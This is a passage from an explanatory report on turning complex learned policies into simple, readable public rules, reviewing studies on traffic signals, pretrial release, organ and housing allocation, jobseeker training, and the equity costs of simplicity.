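| At the bottom of the tree | 94.5% | 81.1% | 75.8% |
| Equally at every level | 75.3% | 66.5% | 42.9% |

The flowchart clearly helped in the first and third versions. In the second, the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance, probably because most people already look at the nearest rewards first. In a fourth experiment, with 440 players across all three versions, the flowcharts also worked better overall than telling players after each round whether they had moved correctly, though the difference was again clear only in the first and third versions.

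Performance fell further because people did not follow the flowcharts exactly. In the first two versions, these mistakes lowered scores more than the simplification did. If the unaided players' score is treated as the existing rule, the first version's flowchart would have retained 88% of the gain if followed exactly, but the people who used it retained only 53%. An authority whose officials apply a rule by hand should therefore measure the loss with officials applying it. That loss could be larger than in the game, because the researchers paid players with a flowchart for following it, while they paid the other players in the first three experiments for their scores.

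### Rules written by language models

In the older methods, researchers had to design the part of the search that proposes new candidates. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes how language models now propose them. The search works like the one for participatory budgeting rules, in which a scorer rated each program and the model built on the better ones. The model can make sensible changes because it was trained on a lot of code and text about similar problems. This kind of search can also produce rules in ordinary language, and *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses it to find written norms for groups of AI agents.

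*EvoSignal* (2026) applies the method to traffic lights. Its programs calculate a priority for each set of movements that can safely share a green light, then give the green to the set with the highest priority. The search started from several established strategies. After each test, the language model used a report on where queues had built up to revise the program. In five scenarios on two real road networks, the main program cut waiting time by 16.8% to 49.2% compared with the best of 12 other controllers in each scenario. Some of those controllers were neural networks, so using readable code caused no loss on this measure. The search also kept programs that struck different balances between travel time, queue length and waiting time, so a city could choose among them.

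Lei, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SignalClaw*, had the language model write an explanation alongside each traffic program. In ordinary traffic, the programs' average delays were within 3% to 10% of the best method's in each scenario. The explanation tells an engineer what the program is meant to do, and asking for it made the search more efficient. But the scorer tests only the code, so a program can score well even if its explanation is wrong. An authority that copied such an explanation into its statement of reasons could be defending a rule it had not adopted, so someone needs to check the explanation against the code first.

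Readable code also does not protect against a bad objective. In their hospital simulation, Wang and colleagues ran one search that scored rules only on profit. It found a rule that an auditor could have read line by line, but that rule raised the rate at which hospitals billed patients as sicker than they were from 0.76 to 0.81, while slightly increasing profit.

Their more successful search, which also penalised such harms, depended heavily on its starting point. The best rule in the starting library already ended the false billing and kept about 75% of the funds. The search preserved these results and reduced the share of patients turned away from 5.8% to 3.3%, but it found nothing comparable when started from a neutral library. It could also edit some of the formulas for how hospital staff respond, including how they weigh extra payment against the risk of an audit. A real authority cannot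 rewrite the motives of hospital staff, so part of the improvement might not carry over to practice.

### One rule at a time

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) contains the most careful comparison with older rule-finding methods. Its method, CLIPPER, learns from cases with known answers, such as whether a customer left a phone company. An authority could use it to distill a learned policy by supplying the policy's answers in place of the known ones.

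In each round, an ordinary program gives the language model up to 100 cases, favouring those that the earlier rules got wrong. The model writes a single rule, made of conditions joined by "and". The program then tests the rule on all the training cases and either rejects it or gives it the weight

α = ½ × ln[(p + ε) ÷ (q + ε)],

where p measures how many "yes" cases the rule covers, q measures how many "no" cases it covers, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both counts give more importance to cases that the earlier rules got wrong. A rule that covers four times as much "yes" as "no" gets a weight of about 0.69. To decide a new case, the program adds the weights of all the rules that apply to a fixed starting value and answers "yes" if the total is positive.

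Kumar and colleagues first compared 12 established methods on eight datasets, including the COMPAS data on repeat offending. SLIPPER performed best, and CORELS came second. SLIPPER, which dates from 1999, builds its rules in the same way as CLIPPER but finds each one by a mechanical search. The researchers then gave CLIPPER a table of the best single condition for each variable. With this table, CLIPPER made fewer errors than CORELS and several other rule learners at all five training sizes tested. SLIPPER did better than CLIPPER only with 2,000 training cases, the largest number tested.

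With 1,200 cases, the error rate was 22.4% when the model wrote the rules one at a time and 24.8% when it wrote them all at once. The choice of language model made less difference, and a cheap one did nearly as well as the best.

The model also relied on prior knowledge of the subject. When the researchers replaced the names of variables and categories with meaningless labels, the error rate with 250 cases rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. This knowledge is useful when data are scarce, but it could also introduce stereotypes about, say, age or marital status, which the study did not test for.

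The rule sets were short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the setup. They are still harder to use than a CORELS list, in which the first rule that applies decides the case. With CLIPPER, a claimant has to check every rule and add up the weights. The study compared CLIPPER only with other readable methods, not a black box, so it does not measure how much performance is lost by making the rules readable.

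### When a formula suits a public rule

A formula works best when the rule sets an amount, such as a benefit, a fee or a tax. Small differences between people then lead to small differences in the amount, and an official can easily explain how a change in someone's circumstances would affect it. Under the housing taper, someone who earns €100 more loses at most €40. A formula is less helpful for yes-or-no decisions. If everyone who scores above 50 gets a grant, a person with 49.9 points gets nothing, however smoothly the score changes.

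Trees are usually clearer than formulas when the effect of one fact depends on another. Suppose disabled tenants get a supplement equal to a fifth of their rent, but only if they live alone. A formula could express this as 0.2 × rent × disabled × alone, where the last two variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Most people would find it easier to answer two questions and then work out a fifth of the rent. A short program can combine the two approaches by checking the conditions first and then applying a simple formula. Many tax schedules already have this form, with a different calculation for each income bracket.

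Formulas can also contain operations that most people do not know. Verma and colleagues' acceleration program uses only two of the car's 29 sensors, but it adds up the last five readings from one of them and multiplies the latest change by 48.79. An engineer would recognise this as a standard control formula. A benefit formula with a logarithm in it would be just as short as the taper, but few claimants could check their own payment. Before the search starts, the authority should decide which operations to permit. It can then repeat the search with more operations allowed to measure how much the restriction reduces performance. It should also round the numbers in the chosen formula and score it again, since 0.4 is easier to use than 0.3987 and may perform just as well.

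A short formula can be easy to follow and still rest on a variable that nobody can justify, as with the truck licences based on credit scores. Suppose the learned policy for housing benefit also pays less to people with newer phones, because those people were more likely to have undeclared income in the training data. Symbolic regression could reproduce this by subtracting €20 from the taper for anyone whose phone is less than a year old.

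The length penalty does not prevent this, because it is the same for a good variable as for a bad one. The authority has to decide which variables are acceptable. If a doubtful variable improves the score, the authority can run the search with and without it to measure how much leaving it out lowers the score.

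## Searching directly for the best simple rule

An authority can decide at the start which simple rules it would accept and search among them for the one that scores highest on the objective, without first training a black box and then simplifying it. *EvoSignal* used a language model to search for traffic programs this way, scoring each candidate in a simulator rather than copying a trained network.

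### What a direct search guarantees

The best rule in a simple class scores at least as high as every other rule in that class, and a distilled rule belongs to the class too. Therefore

max V(r) over all r in the simple class ≥ V(distilled rule).

This is true however good the black box was and however carefully the authority weighted the copy's mistakes. But the search has to be exact, meaning it finds the highest-scoring rule, and V has to be the true objective. In practice, an authority estimates V from limited data or a simulator, so the guarantee covers the estimated score, not the results for new cases.

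Both routes sometimes lead to the same rule. With the heating grants, a direct search and a copy that weights mistakes by their cost would both produce the insulation rule. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) shows that the routes agree if the black box decides each case at least as well as any simple rule would.

If the black box makes mistakes, imitation can penalise a simple rule for being right. Suppose a black box wrongly refuses a group of people whose grants would be worth 300 in total. Rule A repeats this mistake and makes another that loses 200. Rule B treats the group correctly but makes a different mistake that loses 250. Rule B is better, because it loses 250 in total and rule A loses 500. But weighted imitation counts every disagreement with the black box as an error, so it gives rule A a loss of only 200 and rule B a loss of 550.

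### A rule that fits in one sentence

In a marketing study, Zhang examines how much profit a shop would lose if its staff had to be able to tell any customer why someone else got a discount. Zhang requires the discount rule to be transparent, so that people can follow its logic; complete, so that the explanation is the whole rule and not a summary; and conversational, so that a sales assistant could say it aloud. Long rule lists and large decision trees can be transparent and complete, but they are too long to recite at a checkout.

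Zhang therefore considered only one-sentence rules, preferably with no more than five conditions. The words "and", "or" and "either but not both" join the conditions, and any condition can be negated. The conditions used roughly 150 facts about each household's past purchases, with amounts divided into categories such as none, low and high. Zhang ruled out variables calculated by a black box, because otherwise "send a coupon if its predicted effect exceeds its cost" would count as a rule with one condition. A public authority needs the same restriction, because a rule such as "refuse anyone with a risk score above 70" is short but no claimant can check it.

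The data came from a 2003 experiment in which an electronics retailer mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households. Because the coupons were assigned at random, Zhang could estimate the profit from a rule that nobody had used. The estimate includes only the households that were treated as the rule prescribes, and it divides each one's profit by the probability of that treatment. The probability was one half, so each matching household counted twice, once for itself and once for a similar household that received the other treatment.

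Zhang searched for rules using data from 80% of the households and tested them on the rest. The best three-condition rule from the search sends a coupon to households that bought many items at Christmas over the past two years and did not spend a lot in spring, or that spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. The causal forest in the table is a black box that combines many decision trees to estimate how much the coupon changes each household's spending.

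| Who gets the coupon | Profit per household in the test |
|---|---|
| Households chosen by the best neural network | $3.03 |
| Households that fit the three-condition sentence | $2.80 |
| Households chosen by a causal forest | $2.78 |
| Households that fit a three-condition sentence distilled from a neural network | $2.59 |
| Everyone | $2.42 |

The sentence earned the shop 23 cents less per household than the network, or 7.5% of the network's profit, but 16% more than mailing everyone. If mailing everyone is the existing rule, the sentence keeps about 62% of the network's gain over it. The loss looks small as a share of the network's profit because the shop would earn most of that profit by mailing everyone.

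The true loss could be smaller or larger. Only 3.6% of customers bought anything that month, so the estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the sentence and the network is not statistically significant. The search was also not exact. With k possible conditions, the number of sentences with ℓ conditions is

3^(ℓ−1) × (2k)^ℓ,

which comes to 243 million for three conditions chosen from 150. Zhang estimated that checking every three-condition sentence would take more than three weeks, and instead used a greedy search. This finds the best single condition, keeps it, and then looks for the best condition to add. A better sentence may exist, in which case the limit of three conditions costs less than 7.5%.

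The distilled sentence earned 21 cents less than the one from the direct search, as the theory predicts. But Zhang needed half the training data for the distillation, so the network it was distilled from was trained on only the other half, which may explain some of the difference.

A public authority could use the same method if it had data from a randomised trial. It would define the sentences it is willing to adopt, search for the best one, and report the loss against the best black box. It should not expect the same 7.5% loss. Zhang thinks the sentence did well because the coupon's effect did not vary much between households, and expects black boxes to do relatively better when effects vary more or there is more data. The study also assumes that customers do not try to qualify for the coupon, which is less likely to hold for a published rule.

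The authority should also look at who is affected. The sentence and the network each selected nearly a fifth of households, but their decisions differed for 24% of all households, and the sentence selected only about a third of those the network selected. This hardly matters for a $10 coupon, but with a disability benefit, two rules with similar scores could support largely different groups of people.

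### Learning a tree from existing records

Most authorities have records of past decisions but have not run an experiment. These records can be misleading because officials did not choose people at random. For example, if caseworkers sent the most motivated jobseekers to a training course, the course will look more effective than it was.

Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, developed a way to search for a simple rule with such records. They first give each person i a score, Γᵢ, which estimates the net benefit of treating that person:

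Γᵢ = predicted benefit − cost + correction.

A flexible model, such as a causal forest, predicts how much each person benefits from treatment. The person's score is this predicted benefit plus a correction, which depends on how far their actual outcome differed from the predicted outcome and is larger for people whose treatment was unusual for someone like them. Statisticians call the score doubly robust because errors in either the model of outcomes or the model of who gets treated have little effect if the other model is accurate. The method still requires records of the facts that influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes, or a source of random variation in who was treated.

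The search then looks for the decision tree that maximises

(1/n) × Σᵢ dᵢΓᵢ,

where n is the number of people and dᵢ is +1 if the tree treats person i and −1 if it does not. The result is called a policy tree. Zhang counts policy trees as distilled rules, since a black box supplies the scores. But the search maximises estimated benefit and not agreement with the black box, so it is closer to the direct route. Once the scores exist, the authority no longer needs the black box, and the tree alone decides who is treated.

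Athey and Wager prove a limit on the method's regret, which is the value of the best rule in the class minus the value of the rule that the search finds. With enough data, the average regret is at most proportional to

√(complexity of the class ÷ n).

A 2026 review, *Producing Policy Recommendations*, notes that this matches the rate for experiments, apart from constants and logarithmic terms. Each extra level of questions roughly doubles the complexity of a class of trees, so an authority needs about twice as many records to keep the same guarantee.

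Regret does not include the cost of choosing a simple class. The full shortfall has two parts:

benchmark − V(rule found) = [benchmark − V(best simple rule)] + [V(best simple rule) − V(rule found)].

Allowing longer rules shrinks the first bracket but tends to increase the second, because a search with more options is more likely to pick a rule that did well by luck. In Zhang's results, for example, profit in the test rose as the rules grew to eight conditions, then fell slightly with nine and ten.

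The proof covers only exact searches. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) provides an exact search for trees that choose among several actions, but notes that the problem is intractable in general. Zhang found that a policy tree deeper than two levels would take too long to compute on the coupon data.

Athey and Wager tried their method on 19,170 people from a trial of GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. Four counties had assigned people to the programme at random but at different rates. The researchers left out each person's county to make the data resemble ordinary records, then used the county to check the results. They set the cost of the programme close to its average benefit, so a rule could do well only by picking the right people.

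Their measure was improvement over random assignment, in thousands of dollars of quarterly income. A tree of depth two scored 0.098, the causal forest 0.095, and a tree with a single question 0.065. Checking against the county data lowered these figures to 0.081, 0.080 and 0.050 respectively, so the estimates from the records had ranked the rules correctly but overstated the benefit of each. The standard errors were nearly 0.03, so the true performance of the depth-two tree and the forest could still differ.

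The researchers used race and gender to calculate the scores, because both were related to who had entered the programme and what people earned. They then excluded both variables from the tree. An authority can do the same with any variable it needs for a fair comparison but is not allowed to use in a rule.

### Optimal trees for repeated decisions

Policy trees treat each person's case as separate. For a rule that acts repeatedly, such as a traffic signal, the search has to account for how each action changes the next situation. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* does this with a method called OMDT, which maximises

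Σ x(s, a) × R(s, a).

R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in situation s, and x(s, a) measures how often the rule does so, with later steps counting slightly less. The values of x must be consistent with the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. They must also come from a decision tree of a chosen size, so x is zero for any action the tree does not prescribe.

Standard optimisation software then searches for the best tree. It keeps track of the best tree found so far and of an upper limit on how well any tree of that size could perform. When the best tree's performance reaches that limit, the software has proved that no better tree of that size exists. An authority could cite this proof in its statement of reasons, though the proof's value would depend on how accurately the model represents the problem.

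The researchers tested OMDT on 13 small problems, using trees of depth three, which contain at most seven questions. In eight problems, the trees performed almost as well as the best possible rule of any complexity, and in seven, the software proved within two hours that it had found the best tree of that size. One of the eight was a traffic intersection with 361 possible situations, where the small tree performed essentially as well as the best rule of any complexity.

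OMDT also matched or beat VIPER, the imitation method that weights mistakes by how much they hurt performance, in 11 of the 13 problems. The difference was large in a game where an agent crosses a slippery frozen lake with holes in it. On the largest lake, OMDT scored 0.68 and VIPER 0.19, on a scale where random moves score 0 and the unrestricted optimum scores 1. The optimal policy often crossed the right side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its small tree's few questions to copy it there. But the tree hardly ever reached that side, and it had too few questions left to avoid the holes on the left.

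### When a black box still helps

Searching directly loses its advantage when the search is too large to finish. In tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 situations in the researchers' version, OMDT scored only 0.43 after two hours, while VIPER scored 0.80 in about 21 seconds. OMDT also needs the probability of every possible change from one situation to another, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator, which an authority is much more likely to have.

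Ciocan and Mišić (2018), in *Interpretable Optimal Stopping*, studied decisions about when to stop, such as when a patient should accept an organ for transplant. They proved that even three simplified versions of the search for the best tree are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They therefore built their trees greedily, adding one question at a time according to how much it raised the reward. These trees still beat two leading black-box methods at pricing financial options. This suggests that an inexact direct search can be good enough, at least when the black-box methods are not optimal either.

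A black box can also help with long sequences of decisions. If a direct search uses only the total delay after a day of traffic, it cannot easily identify which of several thousand signal changes caused a queue. A trained network can estimate the value of each action in each situation, which provides feedback on every decision when fitting the simple rule.

When data are scarce, a black-box model can filter out noise before a simple rule is fitted. Shen, Geleijnse and Kaptein (2023), in *Making Accurate and Interpretable Treatment Decisions for Binary Outcomes*, simulated medical treatments with samples of 1,000 patients. They fitted small trees and simple formulas either to the patients' actual outcomes or to the recommendations of a flexible black-box model trained on those outcomes. The rules fitted to the recommendations generally led to better results and missed fewer patients who would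 have benefited. Each recommendation draws on what happened to many similar patients, so it is less noisy than a single patient's recovery or death, which depends heavily on chance.

This is consistent with the guarantee for direct search, because the rules Shen and colleagues used for comparison came from simple models that predicted outcomes, not from a search for the rule with the highest value. A policy tree gets a similar benefit from its flexible model, which smooths the scores, but it doesn't have to copy that model's decisions.

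An authority can also combine the routes by including the distilled rule among the candidates for the direct search. The search will then find a rule that scores at least as high as the distilled rule on the data used for the search.

### Why a good simple rule may exist

A direct search is worth the effort only if the simple class contains a good rule. One reason to expect this is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class for which

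error(model) ≤ lowest error in the class + θ,

where θ is the extra error that the user will tolerate.

The larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. All the complex models can be pictured as points on a map, with similar models close together. If every point has a simple model within one kilometre, then any circle with a radius of one kilometre contains a simple model. If the region of good models has room for four such circles that do not overlap, it contains at least four simple models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the mathematical version of this argument.

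*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) links the size of the set to noise (chance variation in the outcomes). Noise makes complex models do worse on new data, so analysts switch to simpler classes of models, where a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that accuracy and simplicity do not generally conflict for noisy data in tables. Breiman had thought they did, but Rudin suggests he was judging simple models by straight-line formulas and by trees from CART, which can miss a much better tree of the same size.

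An authority can easily check whether this argument is likely to apply by first running several standard methods, as Semenova and colleagues suggest. If the methods all perform about equally well on new data, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a simple rule is more likely to succeed. The researchers also examined 52 datasets, using trees of increasing depth and formulas of increasing complexity. In every dataset, the error of the best model fell at first and then levelled off, and the point where it levelled off was often a good choice of complexity.

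The argument can fail if there is little noise. Whether a photograph shows a chair is not a matter of chance, and Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate such tasks. A policy trained in a simulator that always responds in the same way may be in a similar position. The argument can also fail if the simple class is too limited to come close to the complex models. Rudin counts anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper as a simple model, so the argument offers less support for a limit of three conditions. Finally, the search may not find a good simple rule even when one exists.

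The theory also assumes a fixed set of independent cases, and OMDT's results suggest caution about rules that act repeatedly. In five of the 13 problems, the best depth-three tree OMDT found in two hours scored 0.70 or less.

Rudin's 2025 article restates the argument without testing it on new data. The results of Zhang's experiment from the same year fit the argument, though the experiment was not designed to test it. The data were very noisy. Four black-box methods earned between $2.70 and $3.03 per household, with overlapping margins of error, and the three-condition sentence's earnings fell within that range.

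If many rules score about equally well, the score is not enough to choose between them. When Athey and Wager repeated their search for a one-question tree on ten overlapping parts of the GAIN data, six searches produced a rule that treats people who had finished high school, and four produced a rule that treats people with children. An authority in this position can add requirements with little loss in performance. For instance, it could search again for the best rule that never pays more to someone with a higher income.

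## Losses measured in public-sector problems

Zhang's one-sentence coupon rule cost a shop 7.5% of its profit. Researchers have also evaluated simple public-sector rules for timing traffic lights, releasing defendants before trial, allocating organs and housing, and assigning jobseekers to training. Most used real records, and none put the rule into use as part of the evaluation. Several compared the simple rule only with existing practice or another simple rule, so their figures show what an authority could gain but not how much performance it loses by keeping the rule simple.

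### Traffic signals

A signal controller repeatedly decides which movements through a junction get a green light. Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2020), in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, calculated a priority for each pair of movements that can safely go together, and gave the green to the pair with the highest priority:

priority = Σ (weight × input)^power × changeover factor.

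The sum covers both movements and six inputs for each, such as the number of stopped vehicles, their waiting time and the speed of approaching traffic. The changeover factor accounts for the time lost when some lights first have to turn yellow and then red.

Each input can move the priority in only one direction, whatever the other inputs are. An engineer can therefore explain a change of lights by saying, for example, that the southbound queue grew while the eastbound one shrank. If a turning lane is too short for its usual queue, the engineer can raise the weight on that queue. The 1980 credit score would not meet this requirement, because its points first fell and then rose with time at an address.

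A standard four-way junction has eight compatible pairs of traffic movements, each with 32 parameters, for a total of 256. An engineer can inspect the parameters one pair at a time. Drivers could hardly use them to predict the lights, but they only have to obey the light ahead. If residents ask why traffic on a side street waits so long, the engineer can find the answer in the parameters.

The researchers simulated a busy junction in Murray, Utah, which needed 352 parameters because it has 11 pairs. They used traffic recorded on three days in 2019, with 45,000 to 61,000 vehicles a day. The existing rule was an actuated controller, a common type that serves movements in a fixed order and adjusts green times to the traffic it detects. The benchmark was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

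They tuned the formula in two ways. One was a search that tried many sets of parameters. The resulting formula cut delays by up to 30% compared with the actuated controller and was competitive with the neural network on all three days. But the search took more than 4,000 simulated days of traffic to converge, and some of the settings it tried never cleared the queues, so a city could run the search only in a simulator.

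In the faster method, the formula controlled the lights while a neural network learned in the background, and the formula was continually adjusted to imitate the network. This cut delays by up to 19.4%. The formula was too limited to reproduce the network's estimate of each action's value, but it learned well when it only had to copy the network's top-ranked action. The benchmark's neural network still outperformed this version. Since the slow search found parameters that made the same formula competitive, much of the remaining loss probably came from the training rather than the formula.

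Ault and colleagues do not give a percentage for how much performance the formula lost compared with the network. They also assumed that engineers would find such a formula interpretable, but did not ask any. The choice of formula was important, because two more general types failed to clear the traffic by the end of the day even after long training.

Google's Green Light project uses AI and driving data from Google Maps to model traffic and suggest new timings for existing lights, such as coordinating two neighbouring junctions. City engineers decide whether to adopt each suggestion. Each suggestion is an ordinary signal timing, however complex the model that produced it. Google's early estimate of up to 30% fewer stops compares the new timings with the old ones, so it doesn't show how much further a complex controller might have reduced stops.

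### Release before trial

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial or to require bail, which many defendants cannot pay. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, studied 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large city where the judge may consider the risk that a defendant will miss court but not the danger to the public. They wanted a rule that a judge could apply without a computer, and built it with a method they call select-regress-and-round:

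1. Select a few facts, adding at each step the one that most improves the prediction.
2. Fit a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, which gives each selected fact a weight β.
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest has size M, and round them to whole numbers:

points for fact j = round(M × βⱼ ÷ largest |β|).

For example, when M is 3, weights of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2 become 3, 2 and −1 points. For the bail rule, the researchers skipped the first step and chose two facts already known to predict missed court dates. They set M at 10 and obtained this table.

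| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One version of the rule releases everyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 24-year-old who has missed one court date has 12 points and would have to post bail, while a 35-year-old with the same record has 8 and would be released.

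The benchmark was a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees, given 64 facts about each case. The two-fact table performed almost identically at every release rate, so making the rule legible lost almost no performance. Both did better than the judges, who released 69% of defendants and saw 13.3% of all defendants miss court. With the cut-off at 10.5, the table would release 84%, halving the number of people who face bail, and an estimated 13.6% would miss court. Part of the gain comes from applying the same rule to everyone, because some judges released half of their defendants and others more than 90%.

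For these estimates, the researchers used the actual outcome when the table and the judge agreed, and a statistical model's prediction of what would have happened when they disagreed. The predictions would be too optimistic if judges had set bail for good reasons that the records omit, such as how a defendant behaved in court. To test this, the researchers assumed a hidden trait that doubled the odds of release and either doubled or halved the odds of missing court. The estimates typically moved by only half a percentage point, and by about one point when the researchers assumed tripling instead of doubling. No judge used the table, so the study could not show how often judges would overrule it.

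The method also did better on the bail data than it usually does. Jung and colleagues tried it on 22 other datasets, allowing at most five facts and points from −3 to 3. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The short rules averaged 87%, compared with 92% for random forests. A slower method that searched directly for the best whole-number points, for up to six hours per model, did no better than rounding, even on the seven datasets where it provably found the best rule for the training data. The loss therefore came mainly from restricting the form of the rules, not from how the points were chosen.

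The researchers explain the small losses by treating simplification as random noise added to each person's score. Under that assumption,

AUC(simple) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC(complex)) ÷ √(1 + γ)),

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each class. If the complex model has an AUC of 92%, the simple one has about 90% when γ is 0.25 and 84% when γ is 1. Rounding changes many people's scores a little, but it changes a decision only when it moves someone across the cut-off. A rule that sets an amount, such as a benefit or a tax, has no such protection, because every error in the score changes what somebody pays or receives.

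### Organs and housing

When an authority has too few kidneys or homes, it has to rank the people who need them, and many authorities do so with points. Farias, Trichakis and Bertsimas (2013) redesigned a points system that US officials had recently proposed for kidneys from deceased donors. They kept its form, criteria and fairness constraints and looked for better points. In the simulation tools that the officials used, the gain in years of life from transplants was 8% larger than under the proposed system. Relaxing some of the fairness constraints could raise the gain by as much as 30%. The two systems behind the 8% difference were equally simple, so an authority can lose performance by choosing the wrong points as well as by limiting itself to points.

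Azizi, Vayanos and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Fair, Efficient, and Interpretable Policies for Prioritizing Homeless Youth*, extended this approach to decision trees. A computer first finds the best way to match people with homes, without requiring that any rule could produce the matches. This solution also shows how much each fairness constraint costs. Every possible match then gets a value:

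value = chance of success with this home − chance without one − fairness charge.

Finally, the computer fits a points formula or a tree to these values. The method resembles distillation, but the simple rule imitates an optimised allocation rather than a neural network. The researchers also searched directly for the best points formula under exact fairness constraints. That search took about ten hours, compared with 16 minutes for the approximate version.

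The data covered 10,922 homeless young people in the United States and 3,474 places in two housing programmes, one of which gave more intensive support. Communities were already using a simple vulnerability score based on six experiences that make long-term homelessness more likely. People could understand this score, but its designers had little data on which young people each programme helped. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) makes the same criticism of later housing scores, whose weights and cut-offs do not reflect outcomes.

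Under the existing rule, fewer than 30% of the most vulnerable group were likely to be housed a year later, compared with more than 60% of the less vulnerable group. The new rules narrowed this gap, partly by giving some of the most vulnerable people the less intensive programme where it was likely to work for them. Azizi and colleagues describe the loss in overall success as marginal. They did not compare their rules with the best allocation of any form, so the loss from keeping the rules simple is unknown. They also used a decision tree to predict the chances of success. If the real chances follow a more complicated pattern, the study would understate what a complex rule could add.

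Since 9 March 2023, the United States has ranked patients for lungs from deceased donors by a points score that Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues helped to design in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*. The score gives 25% of its weight to how long patients would survive without a transplant, 25% to how long they would survive with one, 20% to being under 18, 15% to biological traits that make a match hard to find, 10% to ease of getting the organ to the patient, and 5% to having once donated an organ. Patients can check the addition, but they cannot work out the two survival estimates by hand because statistical models produce them.

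Papalexopoulos and colleagues simulated 10,000 random sets of weights, 20 times each, and trained machine learning models to predict the results of any other set. An optimiser could then find good weights for a stated goal in seconds. They found that giving less weight to transport reduced deaths on the waiting list until the weight fell to about 10%, below which lungs travelled further for little benefit. The committee chose 10%. They projected about 20% fewer deaths on the waiting list, or 62 a year, and a separate simulation by the national transplant registry projected 40%, or 87 a year. Both projections compare the new score with the old rules, not with a more complex alternative.

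### Training for jobseekers

Employment offices have to decide which programme, if any, suits each unemployed person. Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019), in *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, examined three kinds of training in Flanders, using records of about 60,000 people who lost their jobs between late 2014 and mid-2016. The researchers used a causal forest to estimate how much each programme would help each person, then simulated reassigning people to the programmes while keeping the number of places fixed. The objective gave equal weight to more time in employment and less time in unemployment over 30 months.

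A black-box assignment based on the individual estimates increased time in employment by nearly 20% compared with the caseworkers' actual choices and cut time in unemployment by 8%. A policy tree of depth four kept about 80% of the gain. A considerably simpler tree of depth three kept about as much of the employment gain as the depth-four tree, but it cut unemployment by only 4%, half the black-box reduction. Overall, the researchers put the share of the gain that a shallow tree keeps at about 70%.

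A small tree may retain a larger share of the gain than measured, because errors in the forest's estimates can inflate the black box's score more than the tree's. Cockx and colleagues also raise concerns about overfitting in the black-box approach.

The depth-three tree also shows where the gains come from. It assigns people over 28 who were born in an eastern EU country to vocational training, and people from other countries who speak poor Dutch to a course that helps them choose an occupation. A rule that sorts people by birthplace would need careful legal review even though it is meant to help them. The black box might rely on birthplace just as heavily, but without a readable rule, caseworkers and lawyers could easily miss it.

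A similar study in Switzerland found much less to gain. Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues (2024), in *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment*, analysed 113,329 citizens and permanent residents who became unemployed in 2014 or early 2015, along with a smaller group of temporary residents. When they kept the existing share of people in each programme, their policy trees did not improve on the caseworkers' choices. This can mean that the tree is too small, or that the caseworkers already do about as well as any rule could. An authority can tell which by scoring a black-box assignment with the same number of places in each programme.

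The Swiss trees increased employment only when Mascolo and colleagues allowed more people to be assigned to one programme, a temporary wage subsidy for those who accept a job that pays less than their benefits. The gain was up to half a month of employment in the third year. It came from expanding a programme that worked, which is more a budget decision than a choice about how complicated the assignment rule should be.

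### Who bears the loss

A small average loss can fall entirely on one group. The insulation rule for heating grants lost only 300 of a possible 3,800, but low-income households in well-insulated homes bore all of that loss.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, model an authority that ranks applicants and admits them from the top until it runs out of places. Efficiency is the average true value of admitting those who get in, and equity is the share of them who come from a disadvantaged group. A simple rule sorts people into cells using only some of the facts about them and ranks each cell by its average value. They prove that for every such rule there is a more complex one that is at least as good on both measures for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some number.

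Suppose a city ranks applicants for a training course by whether they have a school certificate. A practical test would show who would benefit more, but the city leaves it out to keep the rule simple. The table uses invented numbers and covers the applicants with a certificate, who rank above those without one.

| Applicants with a certificate | Would pass the test (benefit 10) | Would fail the test (benefit 4) |
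|---|---|---|
| From well-funded districts | 40 | 20 |
| From poorly funded districts | 10 | 20 |

If there are ten places, the simple rule requires a lottery among all 90. The next table compares the expected result with three alternatives.

| Rule for the ten places | Average benefit | Share from poorly funded districts |
|---|---|---|
| Draw lots among everyone with a certificate | 7.3 | 33% |
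| Draw lots among those who also pass the test | 10 | 20% |
| Take those from poorly funded districts who pass | 10 | 100% |
| Ignore the test and prefer well-funded districts | 8 | 0% |

The third rule beats the first on both measures because it picks out ten people whom the simple rule undervalued. Each would gain 10, but the simple rule gave them the average for everyone with a certificate. With 50 places, the city could admit these ten first and draw lots for the rest, raising the average benefit from 7.3 to 7.6 and the share from poorly funded districts from 33% to 40%. The proof shows that some change of this kind is always possible, either by moving undervalued people from the disadvantaged group up or by moving overvalued people from the other group down.

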